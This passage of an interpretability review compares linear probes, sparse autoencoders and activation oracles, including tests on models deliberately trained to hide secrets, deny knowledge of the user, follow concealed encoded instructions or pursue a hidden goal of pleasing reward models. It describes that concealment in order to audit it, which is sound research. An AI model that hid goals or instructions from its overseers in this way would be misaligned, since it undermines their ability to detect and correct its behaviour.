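| Activation oracle | It receives the same activations and trains partly on the kind of yes-or-no datasets that researchers use for probes. | It is a language model, so it can use patterns that no weighted sum captures. |
| Natural language autoencoder | It describes the same activations. | Its main training stage uses no labels, and it can describe anything that English can express. |

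The first row applies even though SAEs train without labels, because interpreting their latents can require labels. Jørgensen and Hansen treat latents as linear probes that nobody has labelled yet, and they need a tagged dataset to find out what each one detects. If a probe trained on the same tags matches a latent, both the probe and the latent's interpretation depend on those tags. On AxBench, the probes depended on the SAEs instead, because they trained on concepts taken from descriptions of SAE latents.

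### What agreement is worth

Suppose a probe and an SAE latent each classify 80% of texts correctly on a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of texts and both are wrong on 4%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are the same, so the methods agree on 68% of texts, and the shared answer is right on 64/68, or 94%, of those. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every text, but the shared answer is right only 80% of the time, so the second method adds nothing.

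Most real cases lie somewhere between. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two methods' errors, then

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.64+0.16\rho}{0.68+0.32\rho},$$

which is 86% when $\rho$ is 0.5.

A researcher who doesn't know how accurate two methods are can't tell from their agreement rate alone how often their shared answer is right. Suppose they agree on about 90% of texts. Each might be 95% accurate with independent errors, which would make their shared answer right 99.7% of the time. Or each might be 80% accurate with a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, which would make it right only 83% of the time. When the accuracies are fixed, more agreement means more shared mistakes.

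### A concept that is true when exactly one feature is on

Suppose a model reading restaurant reviews has one feature for praise of the food and another for praise of the service. Each feature is on in half of the reviews, independently of the other, and the activation has one entry for each. A researcher wants to detect mixed reviews, which praise exactly one of the two.

| Food praised | Service praised | Activation | Mixed review? |
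|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | (0, 0) | No |
| Yes | No | (1, 0) | Yes |
| No | Yes | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | No |

The average activation is (0.5, 0.5) for mixed reviews and for the others, so the difference in means is zero. The loss of a logistic regression probe is convex, and its slope at zero weights is proportional to the difference in means. The best fit therefore has zero weights and gives every review a probability of 0.5.

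Any other weights would also give an AUROC of exactly 0.5. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the two kinds of mixed review score $w_1$ and $w_2$, while the others score 0 and $w_1+w_2$. The review (1, 0) outranks (0, 0) only if $w_1$ is positive, and (0, 1) outranks (1, 1) only if $w_1$ is negative, so any nonzero $w_1$ puts exactly one of these pairs in the right order. The same goes for $w_2$ and the remaining two pairs. A weight of zero produces ties, which count as half and give the same total. The probe can look better on accuracy, because adding the two entries and predicting "mixed" when the sum exceeds 0.5 is right on three of the four rows.

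Suppose an SAE has recovered the model's features perfectly, with one latent for each. Each latent is active on half of the mixed reviews and half of the others, so the selection rule that Kantamneni and colleagues used would rank both latents last. A logistic regression on the two latents also gets 0.5, for the same reason as the probe.

A different dictionary solves the task. Let

$$z_1=\max(0,\,a-b),\qquad z_2=\max(0,\,b-a),$$

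where $a$ and $b$ are the entries for food and service. The latent $z_1$ is active only when a review praises the food alone, and $z_2$ only when it praises the service alone. Either latent by itself has an AUROC of 0.75, and their sum is 1 for every mixed review and 0 for the rest. The thresholds make the sum more powerful than a probe.

An SAE could plausibly learn these latents. If a third latent covers reviews that praise both, the dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly with an average of 0.75 active latents per review, compared with 1 for the dictionary with one latent per feature. The sparsity penalty can therefore favour the three-latent version, although it needs one more dictionary entry.

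| Method | Result | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | AUROC 0.5 | The activations contain no information about mixed reviews. |
| Difference in means | A zero vector | There is nothing for steering to change. |
| One latent per feature | AUROC 0.5 | The SAE has independently confirmed the probe's result. |
| Latents for the one-sided differences | AUROC 0.75 with one latent, 1 with both | The model has a concept of mixed reviews, which the probe missed. |
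| A decoder that answers correctly | Right on every review | It must have guessed or recovered the text, because the presence check failed. |

The last two conclusions are wrong because the information is present in the model but isn't one of the model's own concepts. The model in this example represents praise of food and praise of service, but there is no evidence that it ever combines them.

This example is a hard case for the probe because both features are common. If each were on in only 5% of reviews, "exactly one" would be almost the same as "at least one", and a probe that adds the two entries would have an AUROC of 0.997. It would still misclassify every review that praises both, but those would be only 1 in 400 reviews. On ordinary data this kind of failure can be nearly invisible, but it shows up when a test set contains many examples of a combination that was rare in training.

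### Familiar concepts in new combinations

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a paper listed at the machine-learning conference ICML, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study a case where the probe and the judged method share assumptions. They argue that a model may represent its concepts linearly, so that each activation is a weighted sum of concept directions, even if no weighted sum of the activation's entries recovers the concepts. People often merge these two kinds of linearity. With a million concepts, of which 100 are active at once, they estimate that a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts and a linear one about 20,000. A typical model has about 4,000. These estimates set unknown constants to 1, so only their rough sizes are meaningful. In the paper's simulations, the constant for the non-linear method was about 2, so 4,000 dimensions would still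 be enough for that method.

Three concepts in a flat plane, with directions 120 degrees apart as in the first section, are enough to show the problem. Suppose that in the training texts the first concept occurs only together with the second, and that the second also occurs with the third. A researcher wants to detect when the strength of the first concept, $z_1$, is above 0.5. Only one direction reads off $z_1$ whatever the strength of the second concept, namely the direction perpendicular to the second. Along it the reading is

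$$w\cdot h = z_1 - z_3,$$

where $z_3$ is the strength of the third concept. On the training texts the probe is perfect, because the first and third concepts never occur together. Now test it on texts that do combine them, say with $z_1=0.9$ and $z_3=0.6$. The reading is 0.3 and the answer is wrong. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probe's accuracy on these texts is 62.5%.

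An SAE latent has the same weakness. It computes only one weighted sum, but recovering $z_1$ in every combination takes two different ones, one for texts that include the second concept and one for texts that include the third. If the SAE trained on texts with the same gap, its latent could match the probe on every training text and make the same mistakes on the new ones.

Sparse coding avoids this by solving a small problem for each activation. Given a dictionary $W$, it looks for the code $z$ that minimises

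$$\tfrac12\lVert h-Wz\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1,$$

which rewards an accurate reconstruction from few concepts. In the plane, any activation made from two of the three concepts lies in the wedge between their directions, so the pair is easy to identify. An SAE instead computes its whole code in a single pass, with an encoder it has fitted to the training texts.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 concepts. The label was whether the first concept's strength exceeded 0.5. That concept appeared only alongside concepts from one half of the list during training, and only alongside concepts from the other half during testing. A solver that knew the true dictionary classified about 97% of the new combinations correctly at every size, so the activations contained enough information to predict the label. With up to 500 concepts, a solver that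 had to learn its dictionary reached 92% and the linear probe 83%. With 10,000 concepts, the learned dictionary was poor and the solver did worse than the probe. SAE codes gave no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

The researchers first suspected the SAE's encoder but concluded that the dictionary was the problem. When they kept an SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with the solver, recovery of the true concepts hardly improved. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, one SAE design activated the right number of latents but picked the right ones only 3% of the time. One appendix still describes the encoder as the bottleneck, but replacing the encoder tests that claim more directly.

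The evidence from real language models is much thinner. On the eight datasets of SAEBench's probing test, all three methods did about equally well:

| Model | SAE | Linear probe | Sparse coding with a learned dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 92.21% | 92.21% | 92.38% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.63% | 95.62% | 95.79% |

Sparse coding beat the probe on six of the eight datasets for Gemma, by 0.17 points on average. The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, so they are weak evidence about SAEs at full scale. A more important limitation is that the test texts resemble the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues acknowledge that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so nobody has measured how often language models show the failure seen in the simulations.

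### How often concepts are non-linear

The best-known case of a property that linear probes missed involves a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) recounts that researchers first recovered the state of the board from the activations with non-linear probes, and that Neel Nanda later showed it has a linear representation. The results differed because the first probes classified pieces as black or white, while Nanda's classified them as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

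The problem in the restaurant example also occurs in a real network that models a board game. The model linearly represents whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, but the piece's color also depends on whose turn it is. A piece is black if it belongs to the player about to move on Black's turn, or to the opponent on White's turn, so a linear probe for "black" does badly across a whole game. Someone who used black and white as labels to compare the probe with a dictionary of the model's true features could have blamed both for a problem caused by the labels.

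The Othello case also supports the linear representation hypothesis, because a concept that seemed non-linear turned out to be linear once researchers probed for it with different labels. So does other evidence, such as the strong performance of plain logistic regression against non-linear baselines in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. If non-linear structure mattered a lot for the labels in that study, the non-linear classifiers should have had an advantage, at least where there were enough examples.

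A good linear score doesn't rule out a richer structure. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) cites work led by Joshua Engels, a co-author of the Kantamneni study, as a reason to think that one concept can spread over several latents. Suppose a model arranges the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Along Wednesday's direction, Wednesday has a value of 1 and Tuesday and Thursday have 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.8 identifies Wednesday every time. Seven probes and seven latents, one of each per day, would all score perfectly and agree with each other, but none would reveal that the days form a cycle. The cycle doesn't matter for detecting Wednesday, but it is probably the main thing to know when explaining how the model works out what day comes after Sunday.

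### Feature absorption

Some SAE tests treat a probe's direction as ground truth. The clearest example is the test for feature absorption, a fault that Chanin and colleagues found while looking for latents that detect a word's first letter.

In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and detects such words with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't activate on "short". Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", has absorbed the "starts with S" feature for that word. Its cosine similarity with a probe for "starts with S" is just 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.

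Sparsity explains why. Chanin and colleagues built a toy model in which one feature is on 25% of the time and a second is on 5% of the time, only ever together with the first. If each feature has its own latent, an average of 0.30 latents are active per activation. If the second latent writes both features and the first stays off whenever the second feature is present, the average falls to 0.25 and the reconstruction is just as good. The trained SAE learned this sparser solution. Its first latent means "the first feature but not the second", a one-sided difference much like those that solved the restaurant example. That difference helped the SAE detect the concept in the restaurant example, but here it makes a latent that looks reliable miss the first feature whenever the second is present.

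Absorption appeared in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds trained by other people, and it was more common in wider and sparser ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect something like deception, because the latent can miss some cases for no apparent reason.

SAEBench turned the idea into a score. It starts from tokens that the probe classifies correctly and measures how much of the probe's direction comes from the main latents for the letter and how much from others. If $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ its decoder direction and $p$ the probe's direction, both of length 1, the absorption on a token is

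$$\frac{\sum_{\text{other}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}{\sum_{\text{other}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)+\sum_{\text{main}}a_i\,(d_i\cdot p)}.$$

The score counts only tokens where the main latents contribute less along the probe direction than the activation's full projection onto it. Suppose that projection is 10. The main latent has an activation of 4 and a cosine of 0.6 with the probe, so it contributes 2.4. The latent for the word has an activation of 50 and a cosine of 0.12, so it contributes 6. The absorption on this token is 6/(2.4 + 6), or about 0.71. If the main latent were inactive, the absorption would be 1. Karvonen and colleagues average absorption over tokens and report 1 minus the average, so higher is better.

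### Who is at fault when a latent and the probe disagree

The latent does not activate on "short", but the probe correctly indicates that the word starts with S, as its spelling shows. Chanin and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the probe's direction. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but zeroing it had no significant effect once they had removed its component along that direction. So the model does use the direction to identify "short" as starting with S.

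Even then, what failed depends partly on how the case is described. The SAE as a whole kept the information and did what its training rewards. The mistake is in the label "starts with S", which a person gave latent 6510 after looking at the texts where it is most active. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that a latent with high precision and low recall often represents a subcategory of its supposed concept. Here the subcategory is an odd one, words that start with S except for some that have their own latent.

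The probe can also cause a misleading score. In the earlier toy activation, the concept moves only the first entry, and the best detector subtracts the second entry to cancel shared noise. Scaled to length 1, that probe's direction is about $(0.74,-0.67)$. A perfect dictionary could have one latent that writes $(1,0)$ for the concept and another that writes $(0,-1)$ for something unrelated. When both have an activation of 1, the main latent contributes 0.74 to the probe's direction and the unrelated one contributes 0.67. SAEBench would count 0.67/1.41, or 48%, of the total as absorbed, although the main latent fully captures the concept.

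The published settings make this more likely, because they set no minimum similarity between the probe and an absorbing latent and let any latent in the dictionary count. Chanin and colleagues used a stricter test, counting a case only when all the main latents were inactive and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. But their test stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token. SAEBench dropped the causal check to cover all layers, so the probe's direction is the only evidence that something is missing.

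Linear probes are now also used to evaluate methods that drop the probes' assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with a version that uses subspaces in place of single directions, but its absorption test still projects everything onto one probe direction per letter. If a concept filled a subspace, this test would measure only one direction within it.

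### SAEBench's other probe-based scores

Spurious correlation removal, or SCR, starts with a deliberately biased probe. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, so that it learns gender along with profession. They then find the latents that matter most to a separate gender probe, set them to zero, and test the biased probe on a balanced set:

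$$\text{SCR}=\frac{A_{\text{after}}-A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}}-A_{\text{before}}}.$$

Here $A$ is accuracy at telling the professions apart, and the ideal is the accuracy of a probe trained on the profession itself. If accuracy rises from 0.62 to 0.80 and the ideal is 0.95, the score is 0.18/0.33, or 0.55.

Targeted probe perturbation, or TPP, trains a probe for each of several classes, such as professions, then zeroes the latents that matter most to one of them. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) defines the score as the targeted probes' average drop in accuracy minus the other probes' average drop. If removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 20 points and the other probes' accuracy by 2 points each, that class contributes 0.18.

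Both scores measure how editing activations changes a probe's output, and the edited activations never go back into the model. Removing the gender information that the biased probe can detect can therefore give a perfect SCR even if the model could still recover gender in some other form. The probes are also used to choose the latents, so a blind spot they share with the SAE would affect both the choice of latents and the grading.

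In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, tested SCR and TPP on an artificial model with 16,384 known features. He trained 35 SAEs on it and added a perfect dictionary made of the true features. At the standard setting, SCR ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the trained SAEs. With 500 latents removed instead of ten, the correlation between SCR and the SAEs' true quality was −0.64. TPP had almost no correlation with true quality at its standard setting. On real Gemma activations, both scores fell during training with 500 latents removed. Chanin recommends dropping both, though *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still reports them.

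Probing on a few latents did much better. On concepts that combined two or three features, its correlation with true quality reached 0.87. On single features, it barely separated good SAEs: almost all of them scored above 0.99, while their match to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Every activation in the artificial model is a sum of feature directions, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. The combined concepts Chanin describes join features with "and" and "or", and a weighted sum can handle a plain "and" or "or" reasonably well. None of them requires exactly one feature to be present. The audit shows that a scoring probe can rank SAEs sensibly when the linear representation hypothesis holds, but not that it holds in language models.

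### When shared assumptions do no harm

Some researchers would answer that none of this matters much in practice, and in two situations they are right.

Agreement between a probe and the method it judges can still be informative when their shared assumption is true. If the model does store refusal as a single direction at layer 20, the errors of a probe and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent come from other sources, such as the probe's small labelled sample and the SAE's sparsity penalty. Those sources are different enough to make agreement informative. Linear probes have worked on so many labels that a single direction is a sensible default assumption for simple properties such as topic or language. It is a weaker guide to concepts that people define by combining others, such as a mixed review or a statement that is true but misleading.

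Shared assumptions are less of a problem when the question is only which method classifies better. Kantamneni and colleagues scored the SAE and the probe on held-out labels rather than checking whether the two agreed, so a shared blind spot would lower both scores without favouring either. A company that wants to block harmful requests can choose the higher-scoring method and ignore how the model represents harm. Label errors that favour one method can still mislead the company, and the ranking may change on requests that combine familiar elements in a new way, which jailbreak writers try to produce.

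The defence doesn't cover presence checks or claims about what the model represents. When a probe and an SAE both score 0.5 on a concept, training a small neural network on the same activations is a next step that takes little compute. On the restaurant reviews, the network would be right every time, because two hidden units can compute the two one-sided differences. That result would keep the researcher from reporting that the information was absent, though it would not show that the model uses the concept.

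## Tests that do not rely on a probe

When a probe and the method it is used to judge share an assumption, researchers need another source for the right answer. They can plant a secret in a model, study a model trained on a game whose state they know, change an activation and check for a predicted effect, or test the methods on a practical task. Each of these tests also relies on assumptions.

### Secrets planted in a model

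Cywiński and colleagues built three sets of secret-keeping models, which Karvonen and colleagues then used to test activation oracles. Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B play Taboo, each hinting at one secret word, such as "gold", without writing it. Other Gemma models behave as if the user were a man, or a woman, but deny knowing the user's gender. A version of Llama-3.3-70B follows a base64-encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it.

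Karvonen and colleagues told each model to reveal its secret, recorded its activations as it processed that prompt, and asked the oracle a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?" They compared the oracle's accuracy with scores from Cywiński's team, whose auditing agents had five tools that read a model's internals, including SAEs, and five that used only its text. On the Taboo models, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads internals. On the hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52%.

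The Taboo result is the better evidence, because the secret word appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's training text. The hidden instruction appears in the prompt in encoded form, so an oracle might recover the encoded text from the activations and decode it itself, without reading anything the model had worked out.

Prompting was competitive even though developers had trained these models not to reveal their secrets. The best text-only method had the model continue a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three tasks and lost on the third.

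A probe doesn't fit these tests well because it learns by comparing examples that have a property with examples that don't, and every activation from the "gold" model has the same label. An auditor could take negative examples from the original Gemma, but the probe would then only show which model an activation came from. Negatives from the other Taboo models don't solve the problem either, because with one model per word, a probe can't separate the word from anything else peculiar to that model. Bersia and Gaintseva could fit probes for five secret words because they had trained several models for each word and knew what the words were.

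Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original is still useful if a method can describe the difference in words. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on six models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports. They asked each model and its original for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, subtracted one set of activations from the other, and had the oracle describe the difference. An agent based on GPT-5 read ten descriptions and guessed what the training had been about, and a second model graded the guess from 1 to 5.

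The oracle averaged 2, the same as an existing method called the activation difference lens. A score of 2 means that the agent named the topic but didn't notice that the advice was bad. Only one of the six models often gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions (18% of the time), so Karvonen and colleagues doubt that a higher score was possible. If they are right, the tie could hide a real difference between the two methods. The oracle needed less preparation, since the lens needs about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

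All these tests assume that a planted secret resembles something a model picks up in ordinary training. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give each of 61 small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

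Quirks were not equally easy to find in models that behaved alike. Activation oracles led an investigator to the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but 16.3% of the time in copies that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model's answers. The rate fell to 5.6% when the imitated model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers. Training methods that made quirks easy to find in one family of models often did not in another.

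Benchmark builders often mix ordinary chat into the training data to make a secret harder to find, as in most of the models that Karvonen and colleagues used. Szablewski and colleagues compared eight pairs of models with and without such mixing. The mixing made the oracles much less accurate in two pairs and much more accurate in two, and hardly changed their accuracy in the other four. The margin of 21% over 4% may therefore be specific to one training recipe. The best results generally required the original model for comparison, and an auditor of a real system may not have it. The experiments covered only models with about a billion parameters, so the size of these effects in large models is unknown.

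### Board games with a known state

Board games can test whether a method finds hundreds of features at once, rather than the single fact tested by a planted secret. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained SAEs on two small language models that had learned from written records of chess or Othello games. The models receive only lists of moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must keep track of the position somehow.

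A program can work out which piece stands on which square after every move. That gives 768 yes-or-no properties in chess (64 squares and 12 kinds of piece) and 128 in Othello. The coverage score finds the best latent for each property and averages the results:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\max_i \mathrm{F1}(\text{latent } i,\ g),$$

where $G$ is the list of properties. The reconstruction score uses the latents together. On 1,000 games, the researchers note every property that a latent predicts with at least 95% precision. On 1,000 other games, they rebuild the board by marking a property as true whenever one of its latents is active, and compute the F1 of the result. These are the best scores:

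| Score | SAE on an untrained model | SAE on the trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The SAEs score much lower on coverage than on reconstruction, and splitting can explain such a gap. Suppose a latent is active in a third of the positions with a knight on f3 and never otherwise. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 1/3, so its F1 is 0.5. Three such latents, each covering a different third, together reconstruct the knight perfectly, but coverage for that property stays at 0.5 because no single latent detects the knight in every position where it appears.

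This test still depends on a probe, even though it doesn't use one as the standard. Karvonen and colleagues took activations after the sixth layer because probes were accurate there. The probe's score of 0.98 is also the main evidence that the chess model stores the whole board at that layer. Without that evidence, an SAE's score of 0.48 would be hard to interpret. Another limitation is that the program can identify the state of the game but not the model's features. One latent detected a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board, but it gets no credit on a list of single pieces on single squares. The researchers acknowledge that their lists reflect their own ideas about which properties matter.

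*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tried the test on a new SAE design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. With up to 150 active latents, the new design scored nearly the same as four others, and the paper relied mainly on Gemma-2-2B instead. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) compared eight designs on the Othello model, each with roughly 220 of 8,192 latents active. The reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so the test can separate some designs. Part of the spread may come from differences in training, since five of the SAEs were older public ones trained on activations at a different scale.

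Cao and colleagues also found that the scoring code ignores empty squares but still divides by 192 properties instead of 128, so a perfect SAE would get an Othello coverage of only 0.667. They left this unchanged to stay comparable with the 2024 results. If this also lowered the 2024 SAE score of 0.52, the corrected score would be 0.78, and more than half of the gap to the probe would disappear. But the 2024 paper describes a list of 128 properties, and its probe scored 0.99, which would be impossible if the maximum were 0.667. So it is unclear whether the published SAE score needs correcting.

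Their main experiment was to detect illegal moves without labels. They swapped one legal move in a game for an illegal one and measured how far the activation moved from each turn to the next:

$$d_t=\lVert z_t-z_{t-1}\rVert,$$

where $z_t$ is the activation at move $t$. These steps tend to be shorter than usual after an illegal move, so the detector compares the four steps from the suspect move onwards with the four before it. Its AUROC was 0.68 on the raw activations and about 0.75 on the best SAE's latents. A probe trained on the game's own rulings reached 0.94 on held-out games. The SAE did improve a label-free method, although the researchers picked it as the best of eight on the games they report. Anyone who has the rulings should use the probe.

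*Playing Dumb* (2026) uses known features only to check an SAE before the main experiment. It studies Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of human players at different skill levels. A good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has captured chess structure, so the researchers checked their SAEs against 93 labelled chess concepts. They then used a separate set of concepts to choose latents for steering, which prevents them from tuning the dictionary to the concepts they later report on.

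Artificial activations give researchers complete control over the features, but the way they generate the activations can unintentionally determine which method scores best. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, built data from 16 known directions in eight dimensions. A model's output stage amplifies some directions more than others, up to 100 times more in this experiment. SAEs trained with the amplification removed recovered the directions with a score of 0.84, and SAEs trained on the amplified data scored 0.50. When Xiao and Wilson generated the same features in the amplified space, the SAEs trained with the amplification removed scored 0.48, and those trained on the amplified data scored 0.84.

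### Changing a feature and predicting the effect

An intervention test measures how the output changes when a researcher changes a feature. It is most informative when the researcher writes down the expected effect beforehand. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this for GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The measure is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one, which averaged 3.73.

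To locate the computation, Munigety copied activations from a run with one pair of names into a run with another pair and measured how much of the original preference came back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}}-\Delta_{\text{corrupt}}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in logits. A value of 1 means full recovery. Copying the output of a single attention head, one of the 144 components that move information between tokens, gave 1.02. Earlier research had identified the same head.

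An SAE then produced latents that were far more active for one name than for the others. Setting one of these latents to zero lowered the matching name's margin by 0.7. At the average margin of 3.73, that drop would take the right name from about 42 times as likely as the wrong one to about 21 times. The effect is real and of the predicted kind, but far too small to change the answer. Even with fifteen such latents set to zero, the model was right on 98% of the prompts. Those fifteen explained 31% of the variance in the activation, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%, so the rest of the activation may well have carried the name too.

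Munigety also predicted that the most selective latents would not have the strongest effect. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, consistent with this. If the correlation was computed over the fifteen latents, its 95% interval is about −0.83 to −0.07, so the size of the relationship is very uncertain. Another registered hypothesis listed every possible outcome, from "necessary" to "no effect", so it could not fail. The work is by one independent researcher on one small model and needs repeating, but it is a warning against choosing latents by how well they pick out a concept.

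Interventions can also mislead. A small effect may mean that the model does not use the latent, or that the same information is also stored elsewhere. A predicted effect may not hold when the prompts are reworded. When Munigety rephrased the prompts, the attention head's recovery stayed at 0.96, but the latents had much less effect, even where they were active on the same names as before. In the sanity checks, partly random SAEs passed such tests nearly as well as trained ones.

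### Practical jobs and their simple rivals

Testing a method on a practical task avoids most of these problems because we can measure whether it helps without knowing the model's true features. SAEs have their best record in removing an unwanted behavior from a classifier and finding a flaw in a dataset, but simple alternatives have often done well on these tasks too.

| Job | What the SAE contributed | Simple rival | Result |
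|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a profession classifier from relying on gender | A person found the latents for gender and switched them off | Deleting gendered words | The rival also did well |
| Find a model's hidden goal in an auditing game | Latents pointed some teams to the goal | Searching by meaning instead of exact words | The rival also did well |
| Find the full-stop flaw in the dataset of ChatGPT's texts | A latent exposed it | Logistic regression | A tie |
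| Find the formatting difference in DeepMind's harmful-request data | Latents exposed it | None reported | Unknown |
| Find the academic-formatting loophole in Anthropic's classifier | Features exposed it | Reading the ordinary probe's largest weights | The SAE did better |

The hidden goal was to please the reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Marks mentions the first two results in the LessWrong discussion without giving scores. He worked on both projects and had good reason to make the SAEs look strong, so his concessions are still some evidence.

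He also describes a test he would consider fair, in which a person looks at the latents, decides which ones a classifier may use, and removes the rest. In most of the probing experiments described earlier, a formula or a regression chose the latents, so human understanding played no part. The closest attempt is by Kantamneni and colleagues, who used OpenAI's o1 instead of a person to prune the latents and got small gains at best. That is weak support for Marks, although a person might choose better than o1 did.

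Every such comparison should include prompting. It beat all the steering methods on AxBench, and it was close to the oracles on models trained to resist it. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could spot made-up facts from a single activation, but in an informal experiment prompting was also good at this. They conclude that activation-based methods may not be worth the extra complexity for some common tasks. A commenter in the LessWrong thread agreed that methods without access to a model's internals are often good enough today, but thought this might change. The practical standard doesn't show whether it will, because it only covers current models and tasks.

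### Experiments that could settle the four disputes

The disputes over detection, control, the probe's reliability and shared assumptions have lasted partly because no single study includes all the necessary comparisons. The study designs below combine existing components.

| Question | Who picks the concepts | Who supplies the labels | Rivals and controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does an SAE that loses to a probe also fail at discovery? | A separate team, which plants about 100 different quirks by several training methods | The same team, after the auditors have handed in their guesses | Activation oracles, prompting and ordinary clustering; a random dictionary; models without a quirk |
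| Does the best detecting direction also control the model? | A program that draws squares and pieces at random in a board-game model | The rules of the game, which fix the legal moves on the edited board | Probe weights, difference in means, latents chosen by detection or by effect on the output; a random direction; equal side effects for all |
| How often does a probe win through a shortcut? | The builders of the 113 existing datasets | New annotators who don't know any method's answers | SAE probes, word counts and the last token; test texts without the suspected cue |
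| How often do a probe and an SAE make the same mistakes? | A program that draws pairs of chess properties at random | The rules of the game | A small neural network and sparse coding; test positions with combinations missing from the training data |

In the discovery experiment, the auditors would not know what they were looking for, and different auditors would use different tools for the same amount of time. Afterwards, the planting team would release labels, and researchers would compare each SAE with a probe on the same quirks. If the SAE did worse than the probe, but its users had found many more quirks than the users of prompting or clustering, that would count against the DeepMind team's inference from an SAE's detection performance to the quality of its concepts. If the SAE's users found no more quirks than the others, the main defence of SAEs would be much weaker. The models without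 a quirk would test the causal camp's claim that associations mislead. If auditors who ran no interventions rarely raised false alarms, that claim would matter less for auditing.

If prompting finds 40% of the quirks and the SAE finds 60%, the study needs about 95 quirks per tool for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The many models that Szablewski and colleagues released are unsuitable because they contain only three quirks between them. An auditor who had found the submarine quirk in one model would recognise it in the next.

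Othello suits the control experiment because its rules determine which moves are legal on any board. If a researcher changes one disc in the model's internal board, a program can list the moves that become legal or illegal, and the model's predictions should change to match. Cao and colleagues leave a similar test to future work. If the directions that best detect a square's state also control it best, across many squares, a probe's score would be decent evidence about how the model works, which proponents of causal tests deny. If the two rankings are unrelated, nobody should use a probe's weights as a reference for steering. The case for SAEs would be weaker if no way of choosing latents could match the difference in means. The researcher would have to exclude edited boards that could never occur in a real game, or analyse them separately.

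The shortcut experiment needs the least new work, since the datasets already exist. If a fifth of the 113 probes depended on a cue, the 95% interval would run from about 13% to 27%, which is precise enough to be useful. If many of the probes' wins disappeared once the cues were removed, those who treat probes as a minimum standard would have to weaken their claim. If the wins survived, defenders of SAEs could no longer blame the datasets. That result would also be evidence against Joshi and colleagues, who argue that a detector is more likely to fail on new texts when nobody knows what it depends on.

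The experiment on shared mistakes would use the 768 chess properties, which form 294,528 pairs, and a program can label any position for any of them. Researchers would fit the probe and the SAE on positions that lack certain combinations of properties, then test both on positions that contain them. The labels should include questions such as whether exactly one of two squares holds a white knight, which a weighted sum handles badly. If the two methods' errors were nearly independent, their agreement would be good evidence, and the worry about shared assumptions would look exaggerated. If the errors mostly coincided while the small network was right, a failed probe could no longer count as proof that information is missing. The best result for SAEs would be if their latents handled the left-out combinations when the probe did not.
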